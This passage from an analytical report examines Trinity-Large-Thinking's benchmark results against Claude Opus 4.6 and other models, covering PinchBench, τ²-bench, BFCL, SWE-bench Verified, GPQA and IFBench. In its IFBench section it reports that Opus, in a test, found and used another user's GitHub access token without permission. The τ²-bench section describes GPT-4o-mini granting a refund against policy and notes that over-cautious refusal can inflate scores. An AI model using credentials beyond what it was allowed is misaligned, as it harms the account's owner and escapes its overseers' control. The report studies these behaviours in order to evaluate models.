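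|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 87.7 | 87.1 | 85.7 | 83.5 |
| 4-bit | 90.1 | 88.2 | 89.3 | 81.9 |
| QuantClaw | 90.1 | 89.1 | 87.3 | 85.6 |

On version 1.2.0, the best run was never more than 2 points above the average. If runs under one set-up have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, nine or ten runs of each model would be enough to measure a difference of 1.4 points. Ranking by best run can also mislead. On version 2.0.0, the 4-bit set-up has the highest best-run score of the three set-ups but the lowest average.

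GLM-5's average in each of these version 1.2.0 set-ups is higher than the 86.4 in Arcee's table, which was its *best* score on the March leaderboard. If GLM-5's best is really about 90.1, Trinity leads it by 1.8 points instead of 5.5. This comparison again mixes results from different testers, and possibly different versions, so it doesn't establish the true margin. But it makes Trinity's lead over the Chinese models on PinchBench look less secure than it does in Arcee's table.

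Reporting the best run's score is reasonable because it excludes accidents such as a server failing halfway through a run, when the low score reflects the server more than the model. But a user gets an ordinary run each time and cannot keep only the best of twelve.

### Trinity's own runs

Arcee reported Trinity's 91.9% on its model card without giving an average, the number of runs or the PinchBench version. The card also doesn't show whether the run was official. The PinchBench team carries out official runs itself, on standardised hardware. Anyone else can submit a run, which the leaderboard marks as unofficial.

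The one clue to the number of runs is an April 2026 list by BenchLM, a site that collects benchmark scores, cited in *PinchBench · Kilo Code 出品的 OpenClaw Agent Benchmark*. The list puts Trinity-Large-Thinking first at 91.9%. It gives Qwen3.5-27B 78.5%, which was that model's average score on the leaderboard, not its best. If BenchLM used averages throughout, Trinity's average equaled its best score, and the simplest explanation is that it had run only once. But BenchLM could also have copied 91.9 from Arcee's announcement and put it in a list of averages.

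If Trinity's 91.9 came from a single run, the comparison shifts in its favour. Opus's 93.3 was its best score from many runs, and its typical run scored about 83, roughly 9 points below Trinity's score. A model with a true average of 82 and a standard deviation of 5 would score as high as 91.9 only about once in forty runs.

That argument works only if nobody chose the run for its score. Arcee could have tested the model on PinchBench many times in private and submitted one good result, which is normal practice before a launch. It may also have used better settings than the people who ran Opus, for example by ensuring that OpenClaw passed Trinity's reasoning traces back to the model. The published figures don't show whether the model is very strong or the run was lucky or well prepared, but a few more runs by someone else could.

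### The faults in version 1

Kilo Code's *PinchBench 2.0 is here* lists four faults in the version that Arcee used. Three could have changed a score. The fourth was that the leaderboard identified versions by strings such as "a1b2c3d", so users couldn't tell what had changed between versions.

The most serious fault was that incomplete runs could outrank complete ones. PinchBench let users choose which tasks to run and averaged the score over only the tasks completed. In Kilo's example, an agent that does one easy task perfectly ranks above an agent that scores 94.8% on all 23. Trinity's rank could therefore have been too high or too low, since any of the high scores on the leaderboard, including Trinity's, might have come from a partial run. There is no evidence that Trinity's did, but Arcee has not published the task-by-task results that would rule it out.

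Kilo also found at least one task that was "basically impossible", with a 95% failure rate across 90% of models. It did not name the task, but image generation is the most likely candidate, because OpenClaw Report found that nearly every model scored close to zero on it. The agent may not have had a tool for making images. If every model scored zero on one task, the highest possible total was 22 ÷ 23, or 95.7%. Opus would then have averaged about 97.5% on the other tasks and Trinity about 96.1%, both close to a perfect score. A zero for both models doesn't affect the gap between them, but a working image tool on only one tester's machine could have changed a score by up to 4.3 points, three times that gap.

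The remaining fault was that PinchBench treated the transcript as complete as soon as OpenClaw stopped. Sometimes it wasn't, so the grader worked from a partial record and gave a wrong score without warning. A missing tool call would normally lower a score. The fault probably lowered averages more than best-run scores, because a damaged run is unlikely to be a model's best. It isn't known to have affected Trinity.

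zhaixccc's *fix* (2026), an outside contribution, corrected other errors in PinchBench on 31 March, the day before Arcee released Trinity. In the memory task, the grading code checked for tools called "read_file" or "readFile", but OpenClaw's tool is called "read", so a model could use the right tool and get no credit. PinchBench had also been loading the blank template for new tasks as a real task, which always scored zero and would lower an average of 91.9% to 88.1%.

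The two leading scores show that these errors did not affect every run equally. A run that included the blank template and also scored zero on image generation could reach at most 22 ÷ 24, or 91.7%. Opus's 93.3 and Trinity's 91.9 are both above that, so neither run can have had both zeros. Runs of other models may have had both. Opus's score dates from before the corrections, and Trinity's very probably does too, since the launch came a day later. Neither model is known to have gained an advantage over the other.

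### What version 2.0 changed

PinchBench grew from 23 tasks at Trinity's launch to 53 by mid-April. On 22 April, its developers published a release candidate of version 2.0 with more than 74 new tasks. According to Kilo, the final version has 148 tasks, chosen after comparing the old tasks with more than 780 examples of what people did with OpenClaw. Each task is now worth 0.7 points, down from 4.3 in the 23-task version.

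Version 2.0 also accounts for how many tasks a run includes, so a run of one easy task no longer outranks a full run. The leaderboard now shows how much a model's score varies on each task and how often it succeeds on the first try, and testers can report separate scores for different reasoning settings. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model than Opus, became the default judge. Kilo Code wrote that this made grading faster "without sacrificing accuracy", but the announcement doesn't compare the two judges' marks.

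The mix of work changed as well. When *PinchBench · Kilo Code 出品的 OpenClaw Agent Benchmark* counted the tasks, it found about 120, of which some 30 involved analysing server logs and 26 involved data tables. Version 1 had one spreadsheet task and no server logs. Second place on the old version is therefore not a prediction of second place on the new one. The guide also reproduces the top ten from May 2026, which begins as follows:

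| Rank | Model | Success rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.6 | 73.7 |
| 2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3 | 64.8 |
| 3 | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 89.5 | 87.7 |
| 4 | MiMo-V2.5 | 89.5 | 88.7 |
| 5 | GPT-5.5 | 89.0 | 75.5 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.9 | 71.0 |

The success rate appears to be the best-run score. Opus 4.6's best-run score had fallen from 93.3% to 88.9% and its average from 82.9% to 71.0%, presumably because the tasks and the judge had changed. Trinity-Large-Thinking was not in the top ten, where the lowest success rate was 86.0%, so either it scored lower than that on the new version or nobody had submitted a run.

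Claude Haiku 4.5 ranks above Opus 4.6 here despite a lower average. According to the guide, this suggests that OpenClaw suits some models better than others. Luck over many runs could also explain it, as could the choice of judge, since Haiku 4.5 grades its own work by default under version 2.0. Xiaomi's two MiMo models have averages within 2 points of their best runs, as one would expect of new models with few runs. Averages are an imperfect measure too, because a model that has been on the leaderboard for months has had more time to collect broken runs.

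### Kilo's commercial interest

PinchBench helps Kilo sell its products. Kilo says it built the benchmark to help users "choose from Kilo's over 500+ AI Models" when they set up an agent, and it pays for the hosting and the official runs. It also sells KiloClaw, a version of OpenClaw that runs on Kilo's servers and cost $8 a month in March 2026. A popular benchmark for OpenClaw brings customers to both products. Kilo says Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already shown PinchBench on screen at GTC, Nvidia's conference.

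Kilo had promoted Arcee's models before. Kilo Code's *Trinity Large is live in Kilo!* offered the earlier Trinity Large for free and called it "a powerhouse". Kilo Code's *Sitemap* (2026) lists a post announcing that Trinity-Large-Thinking was free for a limited time. Kilo's launch comment on Product Hunt therefore promoted a model the company was also offering its own users.

None of this shows that Kilo favoured Trinity in the scoring. Kilo offers hundreds of models, its benchmark put Claude Opus 4.6 above Trinity, and it would lose more from a discredited benchmark than it could gain from one start-up's success. It also published a blunt list of the benchmark's faults. PinchBench's tasks and grading code are public under the MIT licence, and outsiders have used them. A contributor supplied the fix for the memory task, and OpenJarvis' *pinchbench* reimplements the grading in separate software.

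People can check how PinchBench grades by reading its open code, but to confirm Trinity's result they would need the transcripts of its run or new runs of their own. Because the tasks are public, developers can also train models on them. The guide recommends the tasks as practice material for reinforcement learning, but warns that a model trained on them should not compete on the official leaderboard. Arcee trained Trinity on multi-step agent tasks and has not published the list. There is no sign that it included PinchBench's tasks, but version 1's 23 tasks were public before the launch.

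Running Trinity and Opus ten times each on all 23 tasks of the older version, with the same machine and judge, would give averages that could be compared directly. This would not cost much. The same guide estimates that a full run of version 2.0 with a Claude model costs $10 to $25, and that version has more than six times as many tasks.

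## How well did it use tools in customer-service and function-calling tests?

Trinity-Large-Thinking led Claude Opus 4.6 on only two tests in the launch table. Both were customer-service tests, and each lead amounts to about three tasks. On τ²-bench Airline, Trinity scored 88.0 and Opus 82.0, which is 44 and 41 tasks out of 50. On τ²-bench Telecom, Trinity scored 94.7 and Opus 92.1, which is 108 and 105 tasks out of 114. Chance could easily produce either lead, and nearly half of the original Airline tasks had known faults. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which covers more kinds of tool use, Trinity trailed Opus by 6.9 points and scored about the same as the three Chinese models.

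### How τ²-bench works

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched the first τ-bench in June 2024. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added the Telecom tasks and described how the tests run. In every task, the model acts as a support agent with a written policy and tools that read or change a company database. A second language model acts as the customer, following private instructions about what to ask for and how to react.

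The Airline database contains 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The model has six tools for looking things up and six for making changes, while the customer can only talk. In Telecom, the customer also has a simulated phone with 30 functions, such as switching airplane mode on or off. If mobile data isn't working abroad, the model can enable roaming on the account, but it has to talk the customer through any change to the phone's settings.

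Guiding someone else was much harder for the models than doing the work directly. When Barres and colleagues let the model operate the phone itself, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 completed 18 percentage points more of the Telecom tasks, and its o4-mini 25 points more. Some of the simulated customers are also hard to help, such as a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered and finds step-by-step instructions confusing.

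A program checks the result, so there is no LLM judge. For Telecom, it checks the final state of the simulated systems, for example whether the phone has service again. For Airline, it makes two checks, and the task's score is their product:

*r* = *d* × *m*

Here *d* is 1 if the final database matches the one the correct solution produces, and *m* is 1 if the model told the customer every required piece of information. Otherwise each is 0, so there is no partial credit.

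### A polite refund that fails

OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* describes several Airline runs in detail. OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models through one interface and runs this test continuously to compare the servers that host them.

In one task, a customer asks to cancel reservation EHGLP3, a basic economy ticket booked more than 24 hours ago without travel insurance. The airline's policy doesn't allow this cancellation. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, looked up the reservation, cancelled it anyway and promised the customer a $208 refund. The correct solution leaves the database unchanged, so *d* was 0 and the model failed the task.

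In another run, the same model refused the same request and passed. A model that refused every request would have passed too, because the program only checks that nothing changed. OpenRouter warns that such tasks inflate the scores of over-cautious models. A model can also fail a task by telling the customer one wrong thing. In a different task, GPT-4o-mini correctly downgraded five bookings but scored zero because it told the customer that this saved $14,965 instead of $23,553.

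### pass^k

A company has a problem if its agent refuses an improper refund on Monday and grants it on Tuesday, and an average score hides that problem. The τ-bench developers therefore also report pass^k, which Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, define as the probability that a model completes a task in every one of *k* independent attempts. If *p*ᵢ is the model's chance of passing task *i*, then over *n* tasks:

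pass^k = (*p*₁ᵏ + *p*₂ᵏ + … + *p*ₙᵏ) / *n*

With *k* = 1, pass^k is the ordinary average, as in Arcee's table. A model with an 88% chance of passing each task would pass all four attempts only about 60% of the time (0.88⁴ ≈ 0.60). A model that always passed 44 of the 50 tasks and always failed the other six would have both an average and a pass^4 of 88%. Arcee hasn't published Trinity's pass^4 on Airline, but if 88% is its true average, the figure could be anywhere from 60% to 88%. Erratic performance lowers a model's pass^k but helps its best-run score on PinchBench.

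### Is the Airline lead real?

The standard error of a score is roughly √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of tasks passed and *n* is the number of tasks. For one run of 50 tasks, that gives 4.6 points for Trinity and 5.4 for Opus. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(4.6² + 5.4²), or 7.1 points, which is more than Trinity's 6-point lead. If the two models were equally good, Trinity would lead by at least this much between a fifth and a quarter of the time.

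Arcee doesn't give the number of runs, but the scores suggest that it wasn't the same for every model. One run of 50 tasks can only produce an even percentage, such as 80 or 82. GLM-5's 80.5 requires at least four runs (161 passes out of 200). The official τ²-bench leaderboard uses four attempts per task, according to Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's collection of benchmark code. The other four scores, including those of Trinity and Opus, are all even. If they were four-run averages too, the chance of all four being even would be about 1 in 256, so at least some of them probably come from single runs, unless an earlier source rounded them.

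With four runs of each model, the standard error of the difference would fall to about 3.6 points. Equally good models would then produce a lead this large only about one time in twenty. This figure still overstates the certainty, because repeating the same 50 tasks doesn't measure how the models would do on new ones.

Variation between runs could explain Trinity's lead on its own, even though giving both models the same tasks partly cancels out luck in the choice of tasks. In October 2026, OpenRouter listed Opus 4.6 with a standard deviation of 2.6 points between runs. Most single-run scores on its list are multiples of 1/150, so each run seems to include three attempts at every task. With one attempt per task, the standard deviation would be about 4.5 points for each model's score and about 6.4 for the difference between two such scores, which is also more than Trinity's lead.

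Mistakes by the simulated customer also affect the scores. Barres and colleagues reviewed 100 Airline conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the customer. The customer made mistakes in 47 of them, and in 13 the mistake made the task impossible to complete. At that rate, a run of 50 tasks would include six or seven that no model could pass. Trinity failed only six in total, so Arcee may have used a more reliable model as the customer, but it hasn't said which one.

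Testers also differ in how they count failures. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training language models, used Opus 4.6 to play the customer. It excluded conversations that crashed, even when the tested model's own malformed tool calls caused the crash, and described this as the benchmark's default. This rule helps any model that sometimes produces malformed calls. Arcee warns that Trinity can do this when a harness drops its reasoning traces.

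### Faults in the Airline tasks

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the original Airline tasks done at Amazon, found that some answer keys broke the airline's own policy. In one task, a customer complains about a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel it. The policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, yet the answer key included a $150 certificate, so a model had to break the policy to pass.

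Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such errors limited scores to roughly 70%. They also found that 31 of the 50 customer instructions were too vague. One customer, for example, wanted to pay with "the credit card" while having two on file, and only one counted as correct. *Benchmark*, part of Princeton University's HAL leaderboard for agents, counts 24 of the 50 tasks as faulty and offers a version with the remaining 26.

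Cuadron and colleagues corrected the tasks and released them as τ-Bench Verified. Their own results, averaged over three runs, show how much the corrections mattered:

| Model | Original Airline tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 45.3 | 78.9 |

GPT-5 went from last place to first, so a ranking on the faulty tasks can be badly wrong even when the gaps between models are much larger than three tasks.

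The faults carried over into τ²-bench. In March 2026, shortly before Trinity's launch, Sierra released a new version of the benchmark family that corrected older tasks. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* credits many of the corrections to Amazon's audit and several to Anthropic, which had left Airline out of Opus 4.6's published results because the test was flawed. *MAD-OPD* counts more than 75 corrected tasks across Airline and Retail, an online-shopping test in the same family.

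Arcee hasn't stated which version of the Airline tasks it used. All five Airline scores in its table are above 70%, which suggests it used at least some of the corrections. But if Trinity ran on the newest tasks and Opus's score came from an older set, the corrections alone could explain a 6-point lead.

OpenRouter's results for the rival models make the Airline column look even less secure:

| Model | Arcee's table | OpenRouter, October 2026 | Standard deviation between runs |
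|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0 | 75.3 | 2.6 |
| GLM-5 | 80.5 | 75.8 | 3.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 80.0 | 70.7 | 1.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 80.0 | 69.5 | 3.1 |

Trinity was not on the list, so these figures can't confirm or refute its score. They also aren't directly comparable with Arcee's, because OpenRouter uses Amazon's corrected tasks (Oliva, 2026, *Auto Exacto*) and always has Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash act as the customer.

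Airline also no longer distinguishes strong models from weaker ones. On the October list, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 75.2%, almost the same as the much older Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 68.0%, below the 74.5% of DeepSeek V3.2, an older open-weight model. OpenRouter uses the test to compare servers running the same model and writes that it isn't meant to measure model capability. Even a real 6-point lead on Airline would therefore be weak evidence that Trinity is the better agent.

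### Telecom and its replacement

Telecom has fewer known faults and more tasks, but most of the leading scores are close. GLM-5 (98.2) and Kimi-K2.5 (95.9) scored higher than Trinity (94.7) and Opus (92.1).

Trinity's score of 94.7 matches 108 passes in a single run of 114 tasks. The scores for Kimi-K2.5 and MiniMax-M2.7 can't come from a single run but do fit three, and Opus's score fits either. If Opus had three runs and Trinity one, the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points, the same size as Trinity's lead over Opus, so that lead isn't conclusive. Artificial Analysis's own test of Trinity puts it behind Opus. GLM-5's 3.5-point lead over Trinity is about one and a half standard errors, so it isn't conclusive either. Trinity's 9.9-point lead over MiniMax-M2.7 is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

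When Barres and colleagues introduced Telecom in June 2025, GPT-4.1 passed 34% of the tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 49%. Less than a year later, GLM-5 passed all but two of the 114 tasks. On 16 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Telecom in its index with τ³-Bench Banking, saying the new tasks were harder, more realistic and better at separating the leading models. It gave Banking 14% of the index's total weight.

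The main difference between Banking and the older tests is how much the model has to find out for itself. In Airline and Telecom, the model starts with the policy and a list of its tools. In Banking, the rules are spread across 698 documents, and 51 of the tools appear only in those documents, so the model can't use one of them until it finds the document that describes it. An average task requires about 19 documents and 9.5 tool calls. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the bank to freeze a card, but the model has to cancel it instead because of the policy for that card and its recent transactions.

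In tests by Shi and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored highest on the 97 tasks, at 25.5%, and no model had a pass^4 above 13.4%. Giving the models the necessary documents directly raised the best score only to 39.7%, so search was not the only difficulty. By 13 May 2026, the best ordinary score had reached 37.4% (Barres, 2026).

Trinity scored 5.8% on Banking, according to Artificial Analysis results reproduced on OpenRouter's page for the model. The closest stand-in for Opus 4.6 is its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, which Shi and colleagues found did about as well as GPT-5.2. The set-ups may differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap of around 20 points between Trinity and Opus 4.5. This result is more relevant than either of Trinity's τ²-bench scores to a company whose support rules are scattered across hundreds of internal pages.

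Artificial Analysis soon removed Banking from the index too. By November 2026, its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* listed nine tests for version 5.0.1, none from the τ-bench family.

### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, or BFCL, comes from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Arcee's model card misspells version 4 as "BCFLv4". The test combines five parts with different weights:

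| Part | Weight | What the model has to do | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 40% | Answer questions by searching the web, and store and recall facts in a memory system | The final answer |
| Multi-turn | 30% | Make a series of calls over a scripted conversation, sometimes with a function or a detail missing | The state of the simulated systems and the results of the calls |
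| Live | 10% | Call functions that users contributed | The function name and each argument |
| Non-live | 10% | Call functions that the benchmark's developers prepared | The function name and each argument |
| Hallucination | 10% | Recognise whether any available function fits the request | Whether the model makes a call |

For the live and non-live parts, the program splits the model's call into a function name and arguments, then compares each with a list of accepted values, so it doesn't need to run the function. If a user asks for the weather in Paris in Celsius and the model leaves out the required unit, the program marks the call wrong, and the model gets no second attempt.

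Opus scored 77.0, Trinity 70.1 and the Chinese models between 68.3 and 70.8. The heavily weighted parts each contain hundreds of cases, so the standard error of a difference between two models is probably between 1 and 2 points. Opus's lead is much larger than that, but the order of the four open-weight models could easily change in a second run.

Arcee published only the total score, but the weights of the parts limit where Opus's lead over Trinity could come from. If the models tied everywhere else, Opus would need to be 17 points ahead on the agentic part, 23 on the multi-turn part, or 35 on the live and non-live parts together. A 35-point gap on the live and non-live parts is unlikely because they test single calls, which are the easiest part for current models. Most of the difference probably comes from web search, memory and longer conversations.

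### Why the two benchmarks might disagree

GLM-5, a Chinese model, scored 98.2 on Telecom and only 70.8 on BFCL, a wider gap than Trinity's. Trinity is therefore not unusual among open-weight models in being strong on τ²-bench and ordinary on BFCL, and Opus is the exception. Any explanation has to account for the Chinese models as well as Trinity. Nobody has tested the possible reasons, so what follows is conjecture.

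τ²-bench may penalize clumsy tool use less than BFCL does. A model can look up the wrong booking, notice the mistake, try again and still pass if the final database is right. Cuadron and colleagues compared successful and failed Airline runs of three models. Each extra or missing database change cut the odds of success by 87% to 96%, but each extra or missing lookup cut them by only 4% to 19%. A model that searches inefficiently but changes the database carefully could do well on τ²-bench and still lose points on BFCL's single calls, where it gets only one attempt.

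Training may also have contributed. The Telecom tasks come from a program that combines small faults, such as airplane mode being on, into 2,285 problems, of which the benchmark uses only 114. The rest would be convenient for reinforcement learning because each comes with an automatic check, but there is no evidence that Arcee used them. Practice on similar customer-service work could also raise the Telecom score, and would help much less with web search or memory.

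Trinity may have trailed Opus on BFCL because it works well when the prompt contains the rules and tools, but poorly when it has to find information first. Web search and memory make up 40% of the BFCL score. This explanation best fits Trinity's other results, and would account for its 90.1% on Telecom and 5.8% on Banking in Artificial Analysis's tests. Trinity's scores on each of the five BFCL parts would test it. If Trinity trailed Opus mainly on the scripted conversations, the explanation would be wrong.

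## Why did it trail in coding, science and instruction following?

Trinity-Large-Thinking fixed 62 fewer software bugs than Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified and answered about 26 fewer science questions correctly on GPQA-Diamond. Both gaps are too large to be due to chance. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, Trinity matched Opus but scored about 20 points below the three Chinese models. The causes are less clear. Arcee chose not to compete for the lead in coding, which may explain part of the coding gap, but nobody has published an experiment that separates the effect of that choice from the effects of the model's design and training.

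### How SWE-bench Verified works

Each of the 500 tasks starts from a real report of a bug or missing feature in one of 12 open-source Python projects. Willison counted 231 tasks from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and 75 from SymPy, an algebra package. In one SymPy task, a user reports that a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic leaves out zero when zero is a root. The model receives this report and the code from before the fix, and has to repair the function.

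OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests, both hidden from the model, that check whether a repair works. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. Tests in the second set pass on the old code and must still pass afterwards, which catches repairs that break something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

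According to Arcee, all five models ran in mini-SWE-agent, which gives every model the same prompt and only one tool, a command line. There is no special editor or search tool to help a weaker model, so each model has to write its own search command to find the faulty function, for example.

### Is the coding gap real?

Trinity solved 316 tasks and Opus 378. The standard error of the difference, calculated with the formula used above for τ²-bench, is 2.9 points. The 12.4-point gap is more than four times that, and two equally good models would almost never differ that much by chance. Trinity trailed the nearest Chinese model, Kimi-K2.5, by 7.6 points, or about two and a half standard errors, so that gap is probably real too.

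Repeated runs would be unlikely to change this. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports results for several models run ten times each on all 500 tasks. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Devstral 2, a Mistral model, averaged 63.5% in a minimal harness, and its runs ranged only from 61.8% to 65.0%.

Vals AI also tested the rivals on SWE-bench with the same harness, and all four scores were within 3 points of Arcee's figures. Its leaderboard shows 78.2% for Opus 4.6, 73.8% for MiniMax-M2.7, 71.4% for GLM-5 and 70.0% for Kimi-K2.5. It did not list Trinity.

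### Why makers report higher scores

Anthropic's own score for Opus 4.6 is about 5 points higher than the one in Arcee's table. Anthropic's score is an average over 25 runs, so a lucky run can't explain the difference. A company testing its own model can choose the tools, prompt and reasoning effort that suit the model, and may have trained it on those tools.

A model's score on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, can vary by several percentage points depending on the harness. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex completed 57.5% of the tasks in the standard harness and 64.7% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. Terminal-Bench shows a similar difference for the later GPT-5.5, which completed 78.2% of a revised set of tasks in the standard harness and 83.4% in Codex.

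But a model doesn't always score higher in its maker's harness. On Vals AI's leaderboard, GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% of SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in Codex. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Runs in Codex and Claude Code took about two minutes per task, compared with seven to nine in mini-SWE-agent. Those products may stop sooner at their ordinary settings to save users time and money.

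Mini-SWE-agent may have held Trinity back, since the choice of harness can affect scores greatly. Devstral 2's score fell from 63.5% to 34.9% when Bjarnason and colleagues moved it to a different harness, a bigger drop than the gap between Trinity and Opus. Trinity might do better in OpenCode, because Arcee had trained its predecessor on coding sessions there. But Arcee has not published an OpenCode score, and it had every reason to set up its own model well in mini-SWE-agent, including keeping the reasoning traces. A better harness would probably also have helped the rivals.

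### Faulty and leaked tasks

The SymPy task described above is faulty. The update that fixed the missing zero also fixed two other problems, and the hidden tests check all three. A model that reads only the first report can fully fix the problem the user reported and still fail.

OpenAI found this fault in an audit published in February 2026. It took the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark. The most common fault was a test that accepts only one way of writing the fix. In a task from Pylint, a code-checking tool, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name the report doesn't mention. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its SWE-bench page, though it had earlier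 estimated an error rate of 5–10%.

Models can pass some faulty tasks by remembering the published fix. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each could recite the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6, quoted a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

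Claude Opus 5 scored 97%, failing only 15 tasks. Unless someone had since corrected the tests, it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI considered faulty. It may have remembered the fixes or correctly guessed what the original programmers would have written. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models, and *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, treats the benchmark only as a link to older work.

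These problems don't explain why Trinity trailed Opus. A task that no model can pass lowers both scores equally, and leaked fixes would favour Opus only if it had memorised more of them. When *BenchChecker* (2026) removed leaked tasks, the scores of the ten leading entries fell by up to 11.8%. If Opus lost that share of its score and Trinity lost nothing, Opus would still score about 67%, 3 or 4 points ahead of Trinity. The true effect is probably smaller, because Arcee trained Trinity on whole repositories of public code, so it may have memorised some fixes too.

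OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind, as the replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after finding that about 30% of the test's tasks were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks, and the leading systems now solve almost all of the remaining tasks.

### Science, knowledge and mathematics

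GPQA-Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions. Its developers kept a question only if two experts answered it correctly and most non-experts got it wrong. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions covering a much wider range of academic subjects. AIME 2025 is a competition for strong American high-school students, with 30 problems that have whole-number answers.

The number of questions determines how much a gap means. The table assumes one run per model and uses the same formula as before.

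| Benchmark | Questions or tasks | Opus's lead, in points | Opus's lead, in questions | Standard error of the lead | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 12.4 | 62 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 12.9 | 26 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | about 12,000 | 5.7 | about 680 | 0.4 | 13 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 3.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| IFBench | 300 | 0.8 | 2 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

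Opus is clearly ahead on the first three. On AIME 2025 the difference is about one problem, which could easily be chance. The MMLU-Pro gap is 13 standard errors, but that overstates the certainty, because standard errors don't cover differences in set-up and the source of Opus's score is unknown. Trinity also trails GLM-5 by 5.3 points on GPQA-Diamond, but this is inconclusive because the gap is little more than one standard error.

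Answers to AIME 2025 may also have leaked into the training data, but Preview's score of 24.4% offers some reassurance. If the base model that both versions share had seen the answers, that was not enough for Preview to recite them. Most of the gain to 96.3% must have come from later training and from writing out a reasoning trace, though the later training data could also have contained the problems.

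Most of these tests no longer separate the best models. The top scores on SWE-bench Verified and AIME 2025 are close to the maximum. In Anthropic's February 2026 comparison, GPT-5.2 already scored 93.2% on GPQA-Diamond, Gemini 3 Pro 91.9% and Opus 4.6 91.3%, a spread of about four questions. All three tests can still show that a model is well behind the leaders, so they are useful for judging Trinity. IFBench leaves more room for improvement. The highest score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench* page in mid-2026 was 83.3%, for xAI's Grok 4.3, some 30 points above Opus 4.6.

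### What IFBench measures

One IFBench instruction is to keep a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. A short program can check this by splitting the answer into sentences and counting each kind. An answer with eight statements and three questions fails, however good it is otherwise.

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) wrote 58 such rules and attached them to requests from real chatbot users to make 300 prompts. They were responding to an older test, IFEval, which has only 25 kinds of rule. Many models scored above 80% on IFEval, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on the new rules. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models had learned the old rules without becoming good at following precise instructions in general.

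An agent has to obey its instructions at every step. If a model follows a formatting rule 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete 50 steps without a breach only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). One breach can matter, for example when another program expects a file in an exact format. Trinity's 52.3% on IFBench doesn't measure how often it breaks ordinary rules, because the benchmark's rules are deliberately awkward. But the result is weak by Arcee's own standard, because Atkins had listed following instructions under constraint among the things Arcee focused on for agents.

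IFBench checks only the form of an answer, so the Chinese models' scores above 70% don't show that they are safer agents. Opus scored only 53.1% and still led PinchBench. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* describes a test in which researchers asked Opus to submit code to GitHub without giving it the login details it needed. Opus found another user's access token and used it without permission. IFBench's checks, such as counting sentences, don't cover that kind of disobedience, which is more dangerous in an agent than a wrong ratio of questions.

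Targeted practice can also raise an IFBench score a lot. Pyatkin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5, a small 7-billion-parameter model, on similar rules, with a program checking each attempt. It scored about 54% on IFBench, slightly above both Trinity and Opus, but only 15% on simple school mathematics problems, since it had little other post-training. *LIFT* (2026) notes that the training rules and their checking programs are public, so any company can use them. It is unknown whether the makers of GLM-5, MiniMax-M2.7 and Kimi-K2.5 did so, but such practice could account for much of their 20-point lead.

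### Arcee's choice of agents over coding

Atkins documents this choice in Arcee's launch post, but he already knew the results when he wrote it, so his account may be partly an explanation after the fact.

Arcee did not neglect coding, however. Sirovatka and colleagues drew a large share of Preview's coding data from their recorded agent sessions, which closely resemble the work in SWE-bench Verified. Arcee has not disclosed how much of the later training went to coding, so we can only guess how its priorities affected the score. Those priorities also can't explain the science gap, unless the time spent on agents left less for reasoning practice.

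### The short post-training

Arcee described only Preview's post-training as light. The scores show how much the two further months of work and the new reasoning traces achieved together:

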